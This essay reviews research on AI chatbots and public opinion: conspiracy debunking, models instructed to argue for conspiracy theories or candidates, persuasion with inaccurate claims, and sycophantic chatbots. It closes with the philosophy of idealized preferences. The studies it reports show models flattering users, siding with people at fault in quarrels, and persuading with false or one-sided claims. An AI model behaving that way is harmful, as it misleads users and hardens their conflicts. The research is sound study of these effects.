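Wang and colleagues attribute the wider ideological gap to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. Here the agreement was with the post that the user was answering. Replies that looked AI-assisted moved further toward that post's slant than other replies did. This made replies more moderate when a liberal answered a conservative, but more partisan when people answered someone on their own side, and the second effect was stronger.

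The evidence for this explanation has two weaknesses. The slant score depends on vocabulary, so a reply that merely repeats the original post's phrases will seem to share its politics. The researchers also had no record of who used ChatGPT, so they relied on software to estimate whether a human wrote each text. On average, the software gave comments only a 28.6% chance of being human-written, although nine of the twelve months in the data came before ChatGPT existed. The researchers therefore counted only the 30% of comments that looked least human as AI-assisted, but people must have written many of these.

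The same problem affects their explanation for the politer tone. Hostility also fell in comments the software classified as human-written, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that polite AI-assisted comments changed the forum's norms. If the classification is unreliable, some of those comments may have been AI-assisted too. The estimates of the overall changes in slant and tone don't depend on the software, but they do depend on the assumption that, without ChatGPT, the forum would have developed much as it had the previous winter. The researchers repeated the analysis with several earlier, false release dates and found no similar rise in polarization, which makes other causes of that rise less likely.

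The two trends were also strongest among different users. Comments became more partisan mainly among less active users, whose writing showed more signs of AI assistance. The drop in hostility was clearer among the most active tenth of users. So the data don't show that the typical user became both more partisan and more polite.

Wang and colleagues call the drop in hostile language a decline in affective polarization, but they didn't measure how warmly anyone felt toward either party. They warn that text alone can't show whether users became less hostile. Someone who has ChatGPT polish an angry reply may post a courteous comment and still be just as angry.

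## When AI conversations spread error or harden conflict

Debunking dialogues work by giving people evidence, but people can't check most of it in an eight-minute conversation. A model that presented false evidence just as fluently might persuade them just as well. In that case, whether debunking succeeds would depend on who instructs the model, and changing your mind after talking with an AI wouldn't show that you were better informed.

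### Arguing for conspiracy theories

In four experiments with 3,996 American adults, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked each person to describe a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned them to a language model that argued either for or against it. The researchers kept only people who rated their theory between 25 and 75 out of 100, so that belief could rise or fall. The experiments are reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, which first appeared as *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*.

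The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o. The table shows the average change in belief and the share of the model's factual claims that an automated fact-check rated as false:

| Version of GPT-4o | Change after arguments for the theory | Change after arguments against it | False claims (for / against) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points | 26.5% / 11.8% |
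| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% / 4.5% |
| Standard, told to argue accurately | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% / 4.0% |

In the first two experiments, the models raised belief about as much as they lowered it, although roughly nine in ten of the theories were false. The standard safeguards made no visible difference. GPT-4o argued for the theory in 97% of conversations with or without them.

None of the experiments had a control conversation, because belief had barely changed in earlier control groups. The gap of about 26 points between the two groups in the first experiment is reliable, since participants were randomly assigned to hear one side. It is less certain how much of the gap came from belief rising in one group and how much from belief falling in the other. If belief would have dropped by 2 points without the arguments, the arguments for the theory added 15.6 points and the arguments against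 it removed only 10.1.

In the first two experiments, people also rated the misleading AI's arguments as stronger than the debunking AI's, and found it more informative and collaborative and about equally unbiased. A debunker may seem more adversarial whatever it says, because it has to challenge a theory that the person finds half plausible. However, the paper also reports an analysis of all four experiments in which people rated the debunking AI more highly. This conflicts with the paper's discussion, so it is unclear which AI people generally preferred.

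After the AI had argued for a theory, the researchers told everyone who had heard it that the AI might have used false information. They also had another model rebut its false claims. In the first experiment, these participants' belief then fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. Belief ended lower, 12.1 points below its starting level, among people who had only heard arguments against their theory.

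The correction also came within minutes and included an explicit warning. Someone misled by a chatbot at home probably wouldn't get a quick correction or a warning. The experiments don't show whether a correction would still work weeks later, after the person had repeated the claims to friends.

### What an accuracy requirement changed

In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The rise in belief shrank by roughly two-thirds, while debunking worked about as well as before.

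This happened partly because the model failed to argue for the theory in 14.8% of conversations. It often ended up arguing against the theory once it started presenting accurate facts, and belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. In the other 85.2%, it argued for the theory but was less convincing. If *x* is the average rise in those conversations, then:

0.852*x* + 0.148 × (−14.4) = 4.55, so *x* ≈ 7.8

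Without the accuracy requirement, the rise was 11.9 points. About 4.1 points of the reduction therefore came from less convincing arguments, and about 3.3 from the model failing to argue its side.

The remaining rise shows that a model can mislead people with true statements. For example, it could make a 9/11 conspiracy theory sound more likely by mentioning that American officials once proposed staging attacks, in Operation Northwoods, while leaving out the evidence about 9/11 itself.

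The comparison with the earlier experiments wasn't randomized, because the researchers recruited each sample separately. Participants in the third experiment averaged 48 years old, compared with 59 in the second. But debunking worked about as well on them as on earlier participants, so they weren't simply harder to persuade.

In the fourth experiment, four newer models with their developers' usual safeguards were instructed to argue for the theory. Belief rose by 23.2 points with Claude Opus 4.6, 20.9 with Grok 4 and 16.1 with Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.2 usually ignored the instruction and argued against the theory, so belief fell by 14.0 points.

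Claude raised belief at least as much as Grok and Gemini did, though only 41% of its claims were false, compared with 82% of Grok's and 89% of Gemini's. Inventing more evidence doesn't seem to make a model more persuasive.

### Persuading voters

Two studies published in December 2025 tested persuasion on ordinary political questions. In *Nature*, Lin and colleagues reported experiments in which chatbots supported one of two candidates before an election. Participants rated their preference between the candidates from 0 to 100. In Canada and Poland, the researchers told some of the chatbots not to use facts and evidence. The table shows how far apart people ended up after talking with chatbots that supported opposing candidates:

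| Election | Participants | Usual chatbots | Chatbots without facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 points | not tested |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 | 4.2 |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | 9.9 | 2.2 |

Each chatbot caused only part of these gaps. The effects were larger among people who opposed the chatbot's candidate. One of the researchers said that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points toward Kamala Harris, according to Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more traditional political ads*.

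People were easier to persuade on a less familiar subject. Before a Massachusetts vote on legalizing psychedelic drugs, Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for or against the measure with 193 people who had no extreme view. Afterward, support was 22.7 points higher among those who heard the case for it than among those who heard the case against it.

In the American experiment, the pro-Trump chatbot's claims scored 22.5 points lower on a 100-point accuracy scale than the pro-Harris chatbot's. The pro-Trump chatbot still raised the share of people who intended to vote for Trump by 1.4 percentage points, while the pro-Harris chatbot raised the share for Harris by 2.1 points. This suggests that inaccurate claims can persuade, though perhaps a little less well. The accuracy scores are imperfect, however, because the model that assigned them gave some passages, including praise of either candidate's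 character, a zero largely for being one-sided.

### More facts, more errors

The other study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, appeared in *Science*. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. They varied the models' size, training and instructions to find out what made them persuasive.

Telling the model to provide plenty of facts and evidence worked best. This moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the researchers simply told it to be as persuasive as possible. Instructions to use deep canvassing or appeal to the listener's moral values were less effective than the simple instruction, though these methods might work better for reducing prejudice, which the study didn't measure. Conversations were more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, by 2.9 points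 for GPT-4o and 3.6 for GPT-4.5.

Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Differences in later training mattered more. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower.

Accuracy usually fell as persuasiveness rose. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to focus on information, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, up from fewer than 10 under other instructions, but the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Across the study, 81% of claims were accurate.

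The researchers also estimated what would happen if someone combined the most persuasive model, training and instructions. Opinions would move by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 among people who initially disagreed. Such a model would make about 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, while the average model in the study made 5.6, of which 16% were inaccurate. Multiplying these figures gives the number of claims of each kind:

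- average model: about 4.7 accurate and 0.9 inaccurate
- most persuasive combination: about 15.8 accurate and 6.8 inaccurate

People would hear more than three times as many accurate claims, but more than seven times as many inaccurate ones. They would have no easy way to tell which were which.

Rand, who worked on both studies, told AFP in a report carried by Vanguard that about half of the effect remained after a month in Britain and a third in the United States. The published figure for Britain is lower, at 36% to 42%. The American figure comes from a regression on individual changes. When Lin and colleagues compared the randomized groups at follow-up, they estimated that 26% of the effect on candidate preference remained, but they couldn't distinguish that estimate from zero.

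These experiments probably overstate what a partisan chatbot could achieve in a real campaign. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, point out that people outside an experiment can ignore the chatbot and hear many competing messages. The same conditions limit chatbots used to debunk false claims just as much.

### Does truth still have an advantage?

People might resist false arguments better than true ones because true claims usually have more and better evidence. The average changes in belief in the first two conspiracy experiments give little support to this idea, but other results are more encouraging.

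Lying doesn't seem to make a model more persuasive. After accounting for the total number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that inaccurate claims persuaded people more. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, Rand explains that a model asked for a huge number of facts will eventually run out of good ones and add worse ones. On this account, a debunker loses little persuasive power by sticking to the truth, as long as it has enough evidence.

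The researchers also told one model to fabricate information, and it became no more persuasive. But the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of how persuasive lying can be.

The accuracy requirement in the third conspiracy experiment is stronger evidence. It limited the model that argued for the theories much more than the one that argued against them. Accurate arguments had an advantage there, but only because someone had instructed the model to be accurate and it had enough correct information to do so. Participants hadn't become better at spotting false claims.

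Costello and colleagues also suggest that arguments against a theory may produce large changes of mind more often than arguments for it. In their first experiment, 16% of people who heard arguments against their theory moved at least 40 points toward the AI's position, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. However, the rating scale may explain part of this difference. From the average starting belief of 55, a 40-point rise to 95 requires near certainty, while a 40-point fall to 15 still leaves some room for doubt.

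Debunking had its clearest advantage over arguments for the theory in what people were willing to say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they were to publish it. After debunking, the share who would publish a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would publish one against it rose by 22.2 points. After arguments for the theory, the share who would publish a supportive post rose by only 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, and neither increase was quite statistically significant.

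People may be more cautious about what they share than about what they believe, because spreading a false story can damage their reputation. This could slow the spread of a theory even when a chatbot has made it more believable. But participants only imagined posting, and they might be less cautious among friends who already believe the theory.

None of these experiments measured how participants felt about the people a conspiracy theory accuses. In earlier experiments by Jolley and colleagues, reading a conspiracy theory about Jews increased prejudice against them. An AI that argued for such a theory might have the same effect.

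### Why ordinary chatbots tend to agree

Most people who discuss a belief or grievance with a chatbot use one that hasn't been instructed to challenge them. It is designed mainly to be helpful, and it usually has only the user's side. It may also be prone to sycophancy.

Developers can encourage this tendency without intending to, because they partly train models on people's ratings of the models' answers, and people tend to like agreement. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), participants rated flattering answers about 9% higher in quality than answers that didn't flatter them, trusted the flattering model more, and were more willing to use it again.

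Agreement can make people more confident even if they reason sensibly about it. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance to the suspicion that a colleague is working against them. They assume that a chatbot is twice as likely to agree with a true suspicion as with a false one. If they treat each reply as new evidence, every agreement doubles the odds:

1 to 1 → 2 to 1 → 4 to 1 → 8 to 1

After three replies, the person is about 89% sure. But if the chatbot would have agreed either way, its replies contained no information about the colleague, and the person should still be at 50%. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a modelling study in which even an ideally rational reasoner could spiral into false confidence while talking with a sycophantic AI.

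Experiments with real people also support this. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, covering four political topics and four language models. Sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and made people more overconfident. According to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, Rathje and colleagues warn of AI "echo chambers" because people prefer such chatbots and often fail to notice the sycophancy.

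Walter and others found nearly the opposite effect with chatbots that argued against people's positions. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) compared the two approaches more directly and found that a chatbot with opposing views changed people's opinions more than one that reinforced them. But the reinforcing chatbot may have had a social benefit, because its agreeable tone seemed to encourage people to use more affirming language.

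Greater certainty is sometimes justified. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) examined both subjective tasks and tasks with a correct answer. On tasks with a correct answer, chatting with an ordinary model made people more certain, by about 0.16 standard deviations, but also reduced their errors by 0.12, so at least some of the extra certainty was warranted.

On subjective tasks, people's certainty rose by 0.13 standard deviations after an ordinary chat and by 0.20 after a chat with a more sycophantic version of the AI, a statistically significant difference. Political opinions and personal quarrels often resemble these tasks more than tasks with a correct answer, because people get no clear result from which they could learn that their confidence was misplaced.

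### Flattery about real quarrels

The experiments by Cheng and colleagues are especially relevant to hostility because they concern disputes with particular people. The researchers first tested how readily 11 language models took the user's side, partly with posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the community had decided that the writer was at fault, the models told the writer otherwise in 51% of cases on average.

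Then 804 people read about one of these disputes and imagined being the person who had asked for advice. They saw an AI response that either took that person's side or agreed with the community's judgment. On a scale from 1 to 7, people who saw the flattering response rated the person's behaviour as 2.04 points more justified. They were also 1.45 points less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing or changing their behaviour.

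Another 800 people each discussed a quarrel from their own lives with an AI model over eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned them a model that flattered them or one that didn't. In an example shown by The Decoder, a user had decided not to invite a sibling to a family event. The flattering model validated the decision, while the other raised the sibling's point of view.

The effects were smaller than in the imagined disputes, perhaps because people already had settled views about their own quarrels. Those who talked with the flattering model rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to make amends, a relative drop of about 10%. The effects held across different personalities and attitudes toward AI, so unusually vulnerable users aren't the only ones at risk. The study has since appeared in *Science* with more than 2,400 participants, according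 to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*.

The comparison doesn't show that flattery made people less willing to apologize than they would have been without AI. In the experiment with imagined disputes, the researchers instructed the comparison model to be critical but polite, according to Scientific American. Flattery may have reduced people's willingness to repair the relationship, criticism may have increased it, or both. A group that only thought or wrote about the quarrel would help separate these effects.

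Greater willingness to apologize isn't always better. Outside readers had judged the person to be at fault in the imagined disputes, but nobody judged who was at fault in the real quarrels, so some participants may have had little to apologize for. The study also measured intentions rather than actions, so it doesn't show how many people apologized or whether the other person forgave them.

Still, the flattering model was clearly worse at helping people consider the other side, mentioning the other person and their perspective less often. Cheng and colleagues suggest this may explain why its users were less willing to make amends. Synthetic contact and deep canvassing try instead to make someone on the other side easier to understand. An ordinary chatbot could do this too, but an angry user who wants support may not ask for it.

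## How long the effects last, and whether feelings follow beliefs

Researchers measured most of the effects described so far within minutes of the conversation. Flattery, debunking and a friendly political opponent all changed people's answers at that point, but a change that disappears within a week does little to an entrenched belief or a long-standing dislike. The table lists the main experiments that surveyed people again. The last column shows whether persistence was measured by comparing the randomized groups ("groups"), comparing the treated group with its own earlier ratings ("before–after"), or running a regression on individual changes.

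| Study | Target | Immediate effect | Follow-up | What remained | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, 2024 | Fact: a conspiracy theory | −16.8 points | 2 months | No detectable rebound | Before–after |
| Rabb and colleagues | Fact: an antisemitic theory | −13.1 points | 5–6 weeks | 80%; 49%; still significant | Before–after; regression; groups |
| Rabb and colleagues | Feeling: Jews, among people who disliked them | +7.3 points | 5–6 weeks | 53%; not significant | Regression; groups |
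| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | Policy: British issues | About 10 points | 1 month | 36–42% | Share of immediate effect |
| Lin and colleagues | Vote: Trump or Harris | 2.9 points | About 1 month | About a third; 26%, not significant | Regression; groups |
| Walter | Policy: aid to Ukraine | 0.39 points out of 7 | About 1 month | Still significant | Groups |
| Costello and colleagues, AI canvassing | Feeling: undocumented immigrants | *d* = −0.12 | 5 weeks | −2.56 points out of 100 | Groups |
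| Crabtree and colleagues | Feeling: transgender people | +3.9 degrees | 1 week | +1.7, not significant | Groups |
| Crabtree and colleagues | Behaviour: intention to act for transgender rights | +0.23 standard deviations | 1 week | +0.04, not significant | Groups |
| Lira Luttges and colleagues | Feeling: Republicans | +9.8 degrees | 1 week | +1.0, not significant; 21% | Groups; groups, using ranks |
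| Kim and colleagues | Feeling: the opposing party | +4.3 degrees | 4 weeks or more | About +0.5, not significant | Groups |

The effect on belief in conspiracy theories lasted longest. About two-fifths of the effect on British policy opinions remained after a month, while the effect on warmth toward political parties had mostly faded within a week to a month. The main exception among feelings was a small reduction in prejudice toward undocumented immigrants, which was still detectable after five weeks. None of these studies tested whether changes in behaviour lasted.

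Even large effects can shrink to very little over a longer period. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 at a follow-up five to ten months later, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4.

Like changes in factual beliefs, changes in attitudes and moral judgments can last for a while. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) describes an experiment with 400 people in which a reflective conversation with an AI raised intellectual humility, roughly a willingness to accept that you may be wrong. The gain was moderate, about 0.4 standard deviations, and just as large after 14 days. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that a chatbot's influence on moral judgments was also present after two weeks, but the study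 had only about 50 participants and the two-week result was barely significant (*p* = 0.043). Two weeks is also short compared with the two months of the conspiracy experiment.

### Beliefs and feelings in the same study

Comparing how long beliefs and feelings last is fairer within studies that measured both than across studies with different participants and topics. At follow-up in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who had talked with an agreeing opponent retained about 40% of the change in where they placed the other party, but only about an eighth of the added warmth. This suggests that feelings fade faster, though neither remaining effect was clearly distinguishable from zero.

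In the antisemitism study, by contrast, Rabb and colleagues used regressions to estimate that about half of the effect persisted for both belief and feelings, though the estimate for feelings is much less precise, with a confidence interval from 39% to 69%.

Feelings also may not follow beliefs closely. Participants who endorsed more antisemitic theories viewed Jews less favourably, and this link was stronger than for other conspiracy theories. But debunking the theories noticeably improved feelings only among people who already disliked Jews. Positions and warmth also changed separately in the experiments by Walter and by Kim and colleagues. Correcting a belief probably improves feelings only when the belief was supporting a dislike, and most experiments didn't check whether it was.

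### Why party warmth faded faster

Differences in measurement explain only part of why the effect on belief in conspiracy theories lasted better than the effect on warmth toward Republicans. The before–after figure for conspiracy theories may overstate how much of the effect lasted, but even in Costello and colleagues' cautious check for drop-outs, about three-quarters of the original effect remained. In the comparison of randomized groups, about 11% of the effect on warmth toward Republicans remained after only a week.

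The follow-up questions may matter more than the statistics. Rabb and colleagues showed people the summary of their own theory again before asking them to rate it. The summary could have reminded them of the AI's rebuttal or of their previous rating, which some people may have wanted to match. A feeling thermometer for Republicans contains no reminder of the chatbot.

People who remember why a theory is false can use that reason again whenever the theory comes up, whereas a good mood leaves them nothing to reuse. But warmth toward Republicans didn't come merely from enjoying a chat. In the experiment that also had a video-game group, a language model rated the pet chatbot as slightly more empathic than the Republican one and about equally friendly, yet only the Republican chatbot raised warmth. One untested explanation is that people briefly pictured the Republican they had just talked to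 when they rated Republicans in general, and a week later pictured politicians from the news again.

Hearing a reason isn't enough to make a change last, either. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026) reports two experiments with 6,983 people in which fact-checks changed beliefs at once, but the effects largely faded within two weeks. "Accuracy reminders", which made the corrections easier to recall, made the effects last significantly longer. This supports the idea that the effects fade partly because the correction no longer comes to mind. A debunking dialogue might be easier to remember because it answers the person's own argument, but no experiment has compared how long the effects of tailored and generic corrections last.

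Most Democrats hear something bad about Republicans every day, while the Kennedy assassination is rarely in the news. Lira Luttges and colleagues expected their effect to fade partly because people keep hearing such hostile messages. But the reduction in prejudice toward undocumented immigrants lasted through part of the 2024 election campaign. *Deep Canvass, Deep Change* (2019), a research brief on human canvassing about immigration, reports effects that lasted at least six months, through the anti-immigrant rhetoric of the 2018 midterm elections. The brief promotes the method, so it is weaker evidence than a full research paper. Still, hostile messages don't always erase an improvement. To find out how much they contribute to fading, researchers would have to record what participants heard between surveys, or vary it.

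The debunking dialogues took only about eight minutes, so a short conversation can have a lasting effect on some outcomes. Five minutes with a chatbot is very little compared with years of disliking a party, but doubling the length did little for warmth. One week after a conversation with the Republican chatbot, the effect was *d* = 0.15 for ten minutes and 0.11 for five, which was not a significant difference. These figures come from separate samples and don't adjust for starting warmth, so the comparison is only a rough test.

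Several conversations spread over weeks might work better than one long one, if people were willing to have them. But Kim and colleagues found that talking to an opponent made people less willing to have such discussions again. On a five-point scale, willingness was 0.63 points lower after talking to an agreeing opponent than after talking to an agreeing ally, even though talking to an agreeing opponent raised warmth most. It was 0.82 points lower after talking to a disagreeing opponent.

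### Facts, stories and stereotypes

Debunking works through counter-evidence, whereas stories predicted change in AI canvassing and stereotype-breaking information distinguished the party chatbots. In the November 2026 version of *Just the facts*, which adds a second experiment and a closer analysis of the conversations, belief fell by 10.9 points after an ordinary debunking dialogue and by 3.8 points when the AI had to argue without evidence. Earlier results had suggested that arguments without evidence had no effect. The smaller drop may be a real effect or mostly regression to the mean, since belief also fell by 1.4 points in the second experiment's control group.

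The AI without evidence used far more stories and analogies than the ordinary version, but made only about 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. It also appealed to people's feelings, for example by asking them to think of the victims and first responders of 9/11. Across the conversations in four versions of the experiment, belief tended to fall more when the AI gave more evidence and referred to credible sources more often. Rapport, stories and appeals to empathy made no clear difference.

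Lira Luttges and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of more than 500 studies in which contact between people reduced prejudice mainly by lowering anxiety and increasing empathy. Knowledge about the group mattered less. They suggest that chatbots work more through information, but they didn't test this by varying how much the chatbot contradicted stereotypes.

These findings may be consistent because evidence can refute the claim behind a conspiracy theory, while unease about a group often doesn't depend on a factual claim. Thinking about a firefighter who died on 9/11 doesn't give anyone a reason to doubt that explosives brought down the towers. A Republican chatbot that says it cares about the environment can correct a factual mistake and also make Republicans easier to like.

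The evidence for facts and the evidence for stories also differ in strength. The debunking researchers randomly assigned people to an AI that argued with or without facts, although removing the facts also removed sources and precise detail. For stories, only the research on human canvassers included a randomized comparison of this kind. No experiment has yet given some people facts and others stories about the same group, then measured both beliefs and warmth.

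### Is AI dialogue unusual?

AI debunking has reduced belief in conspiracy theories more than earlier methods typically did. *The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories* (2023), a systematic review of 25 studies, judged most of the methods ineffective. Lukasz Stasielowicz's meta-analysis, *The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs*, pooled 273 results from 56 samples with 27,996 people. The average effect was 0.16 standard deviations, according to Dolan (2026), in *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work*. The debunking dialogues in the 2024 experiment had effects of 0.79 and 1.15.

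These numbers exaggerate the difference because the 2024 experiment admitted only believers, which inflated *d*. But even with a standard deviation of 30 points, which is high for a 0-to-100 scale, the smaller of the two effects would be 12.3 / 30 = 0.41, more than twice the average in the meta-analysis.

The dialogues also have many of the features that Stasielowicz found in the more successful interventions. Checking specific claims worked better than teaching general scepticism, and offering another explanation for the event helped. Effects were larger when the arguments addressed the belief the researchers measured, and slightly larger when people started with stronger beliefs. AI dialogue may therefore be an especially good version of an approach that already worked somewhat, because a model can find a relevant answer to almost any theory.

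The tailored answer seems to matter more than the conversation itself. In the second experiment in *Just the facts*, some people read a single message that responded to their own reasons for believing. This had an estimated 79% of the full dialogue's effect (plausible range 58% to 101%). The result helps explain why the generic fact sheets about the Trump and Kirk shootings did so poorly. Costello, Pennycook and Rand suggest that people might debunk theories about as well as an AI if they could supply comparable evidence.

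How unusual this persistence is remains less clear. Two months without a rebound is long compared with fact-checks whose effects fade within two weeks, but most studies in the meta-analysis measured only immediate change. AI has no clear advantage in changing feelings. The warmth that Democrats and Republicans gained from video calls with other people was gone after three months, and the party chatbots' effects faded at least as quickly. The doorstep conversations in Miami reduced prejudice more at first than either AI canvassing study did, and their effect lasted at least three months.

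### Weaknesses the studies share

Nearly all the participants were paid online volunteers, most of them American. In *Just the facts*, 56% had a bachelor's degree, compared with 36% of American adults aged 25 and older, and fewer were Christian (45% versus 62%). They didn't know when they signed up that the study was about conspiracy theories, so they hadn't volunteered to have their beliefs challenged. Debunking also worked on less attentive participants in a supplementary study by Costello and colleagues, where belief fell by 11.0 points among people who mostly take commercial surveys. These samples don't show how people who organize their lives around a conspiracy theory or a hatred would respond.

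Participants may also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Kim and colleagues argue that this can't easily explain differences between their groups, because everyone had the same kind of conversation with a partisan chatbot. They also cite research in which revealing an experiment's purpose hardly changed its results. They still treat their immediate effects as upper limits on lasting change. Disguising the follow-up as an unrelated survey, as they and Walter did, makes it harder for participants to guess which answers the researchers want. The follow-up on antisemitic theories couldn't be disguised this way, because people saw their own theory again.

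Drop-out was sometimes severe. The study of Democrats lost about 16% of its participants after a week, the antisemitism study lost 27% after five weeks, and the study by Crabtree and colleagues lost 57% after one week. Even when groups lose similar shares of people, the comparison may be unfair, because different kinds of people may have left each group. The conversation itself can also make people quit. In the second experiment in *Just the facts*, 5.1% quit during the full dialogue, compared with 0.8% of those who got the single message.

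Many Democrats rated Republicans at or near zero, where the scale can't record any further dislike. Two people who answer zero may differ greatly in hostility, and a conversation could soften the more hostile one without changing that person's rating. The ratings of support for political violence in the Kirk experiment had a similar problem.

Few researchers have tested repeated conversations. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people for a month as they judged whether news items were real or fake. With the AI's help, their accuracy improved by an average of 21%. But on new items without help, they did 15.3% worse in the fourth week than at the start. Everyone used the AI, so there was no comparison group, and fatigue or boredom might explain some of the decline. The study measured how well people spotted fakes, not whether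 corrected beliefs lasted, but it gives a reason to doubt that more conversations are always better.

### A trial that could settle the matter

A better trial would recruit people who both dislike a group and believe something false about it. It would randomly assign them to conversations with tailored facts, true stories about members of the group, or both, or to control conversations. Half the participants in each condition would have one conversation, and the other half would have four over a month. Everyone would rate the belief and their warmth toward the group on the same scales, and make a choice with real consequences, such as whether to share money with a member of the group.

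The follow-up should look like an unrelated survey and include people who quit the conversations. The researchers could randomly assign each person to receive it after a week, a month or six months, much as *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* treated the delay as part of the experiment. Each person would then answer only one follow-up, so an earlier one couldn't affect their answers.

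Such a trial would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* = 0.12, the initial size of the AI canvassing effect, a simple comparison needs about this many people in each group:

*n* = 2 × (2.8 / 0.12)² ≈ 1,090

If 27% dropped out, the researchers would need to recruit about 1,500 people per group, or 6,000 for the four kinds of conversation at a single follow-up date. Comparing one conversation with four, or surveying separate people at each date, would require several times as many people. Adjusting for starting ratings would reduce these numbers considerably.

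If false beliefs sustain the dislike, tailored facts should raise warmth, and the warmth should last about as long as the corrected beliefs. If stories raised warmth just as much without changing the false belief, the dislike would depend less on that belief than the antisemitism study suggests. If four conversations left no more warmth after six months than one did, having too few conversations would be a poor explanation for why warmth toward the opposing party fades.

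## What the results say about idealized preferences

Even a trial like that would only show how people feel after losing one or two false beliefs. Idealized preferences are what people would want after losing all their relevant false beliefs and reflecting well, so nobody can observe them directly. At best, an experiment shows which way people's attitudes shift when part of that process takes place. How much we can infer from that shift depends on what "reflecting well" means, and philosophers define it quite differently.

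### Which desires survive the facts

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the American philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a test for desires that he called cognitive psychotherapy. The person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant information to mind, at a time when it can affect the desire. Nobody praises, blames or pressures them, so only facts and logic can change the desire. Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive this treatment and irrational if it would fade. The relevant information is limited to what the science of the day and publicly accessible evidence support.

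Brandt described four kinds of mistake that make a desire likely to fade. He wasn't writing mainly about hostility, but each of them can produce it:

- False belief: a man hates his neighbours because he wrongly thinks they reported him to the tax office.
- Untypical examples: a woman whom one immigrant robbed comes to fear immigrants in general.
- Attitudes absorbed from others: a child learns contempt for a group from parents and films, although meeting its members would never have produced that contempt.
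- Early deprivation: someone who grew up without security craves it so much as an adult that every rival looks like a threat.

Debunking dialogues address only false beliefs. Synthetic contact and deep canvassing may also help correct attitudes based on untypical examples, since a Democrat who knows Republicans mainly from the news gets another example to think about. None of the experiments comes close to the repeated, vivid exposure that Brandt had in mind.

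Brandt saw that a loose version of his test would count too many desires as irrational. With enough deconditioning, someone could conceivably lose a liking for Christmas carols or affection for their mother. He therefore counted a desire as irrational "only to the extent that repeated self-stimulations would actually diminish it". The philosopher Adrian Piper, who quotes this passage in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, objects that what would "actually" happen under treatment nobody has undergone is still hypothetical. That's true, but experiments in which people confront evidence can at least show which answers are more likely.

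For Brandt, a hatred that survived cognitive psychotherapy would count as rational, in the sense that no available fact would remove it, even if it wasn't good. He hoped that people who had undergone this therapy would choose a society with a utilitarian moral code, which gives weight to everyone's welfare. In the chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, Piper argues that this choice would depend mainly on the benevolence they already had. If so, information can help well-meaning people see whom they have misjudged, but it may have little effect on people who never wished the others well.

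### An ideal adviser and the hope of agreement

In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton asks what a fully informed version of you would want the actual you to want. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids.

The adviser's feelings can differ from its advice. Suppose a fully informed version of you no longer resented an old friend who had betrayed you. It might still want you to stay away from the friend, because it knows you would lose your temper. Idealized preferences could therefore be free of hatred and still not favour reconciliation.

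Unlike Railton's account of a person's good, Michael Smith's account of moral reasons in *The Moral Problem* (1994) requires different people's advisers to agree. Smith holds that you have a reason to do what your fully rational self would want you to do, and that all fully rational people would converge on the same desires about what to do in given circumstances. If Anna's rational self wanted her to humiliate Ben, Ben's rational self would have to agree that this was the thing to do in Anna's position. It's hard to imagine much mutual hatred surviving that condition. But Smith's claim is about people who reason perfectly, and he accepts that if they didn't converge, there would be no such reasons.

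### What people would want together

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes a goal for a future AI powerful enough to shape the world. The AI would work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. It would act only where it predicted strong agreement among many people's wishes, and it would need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about.

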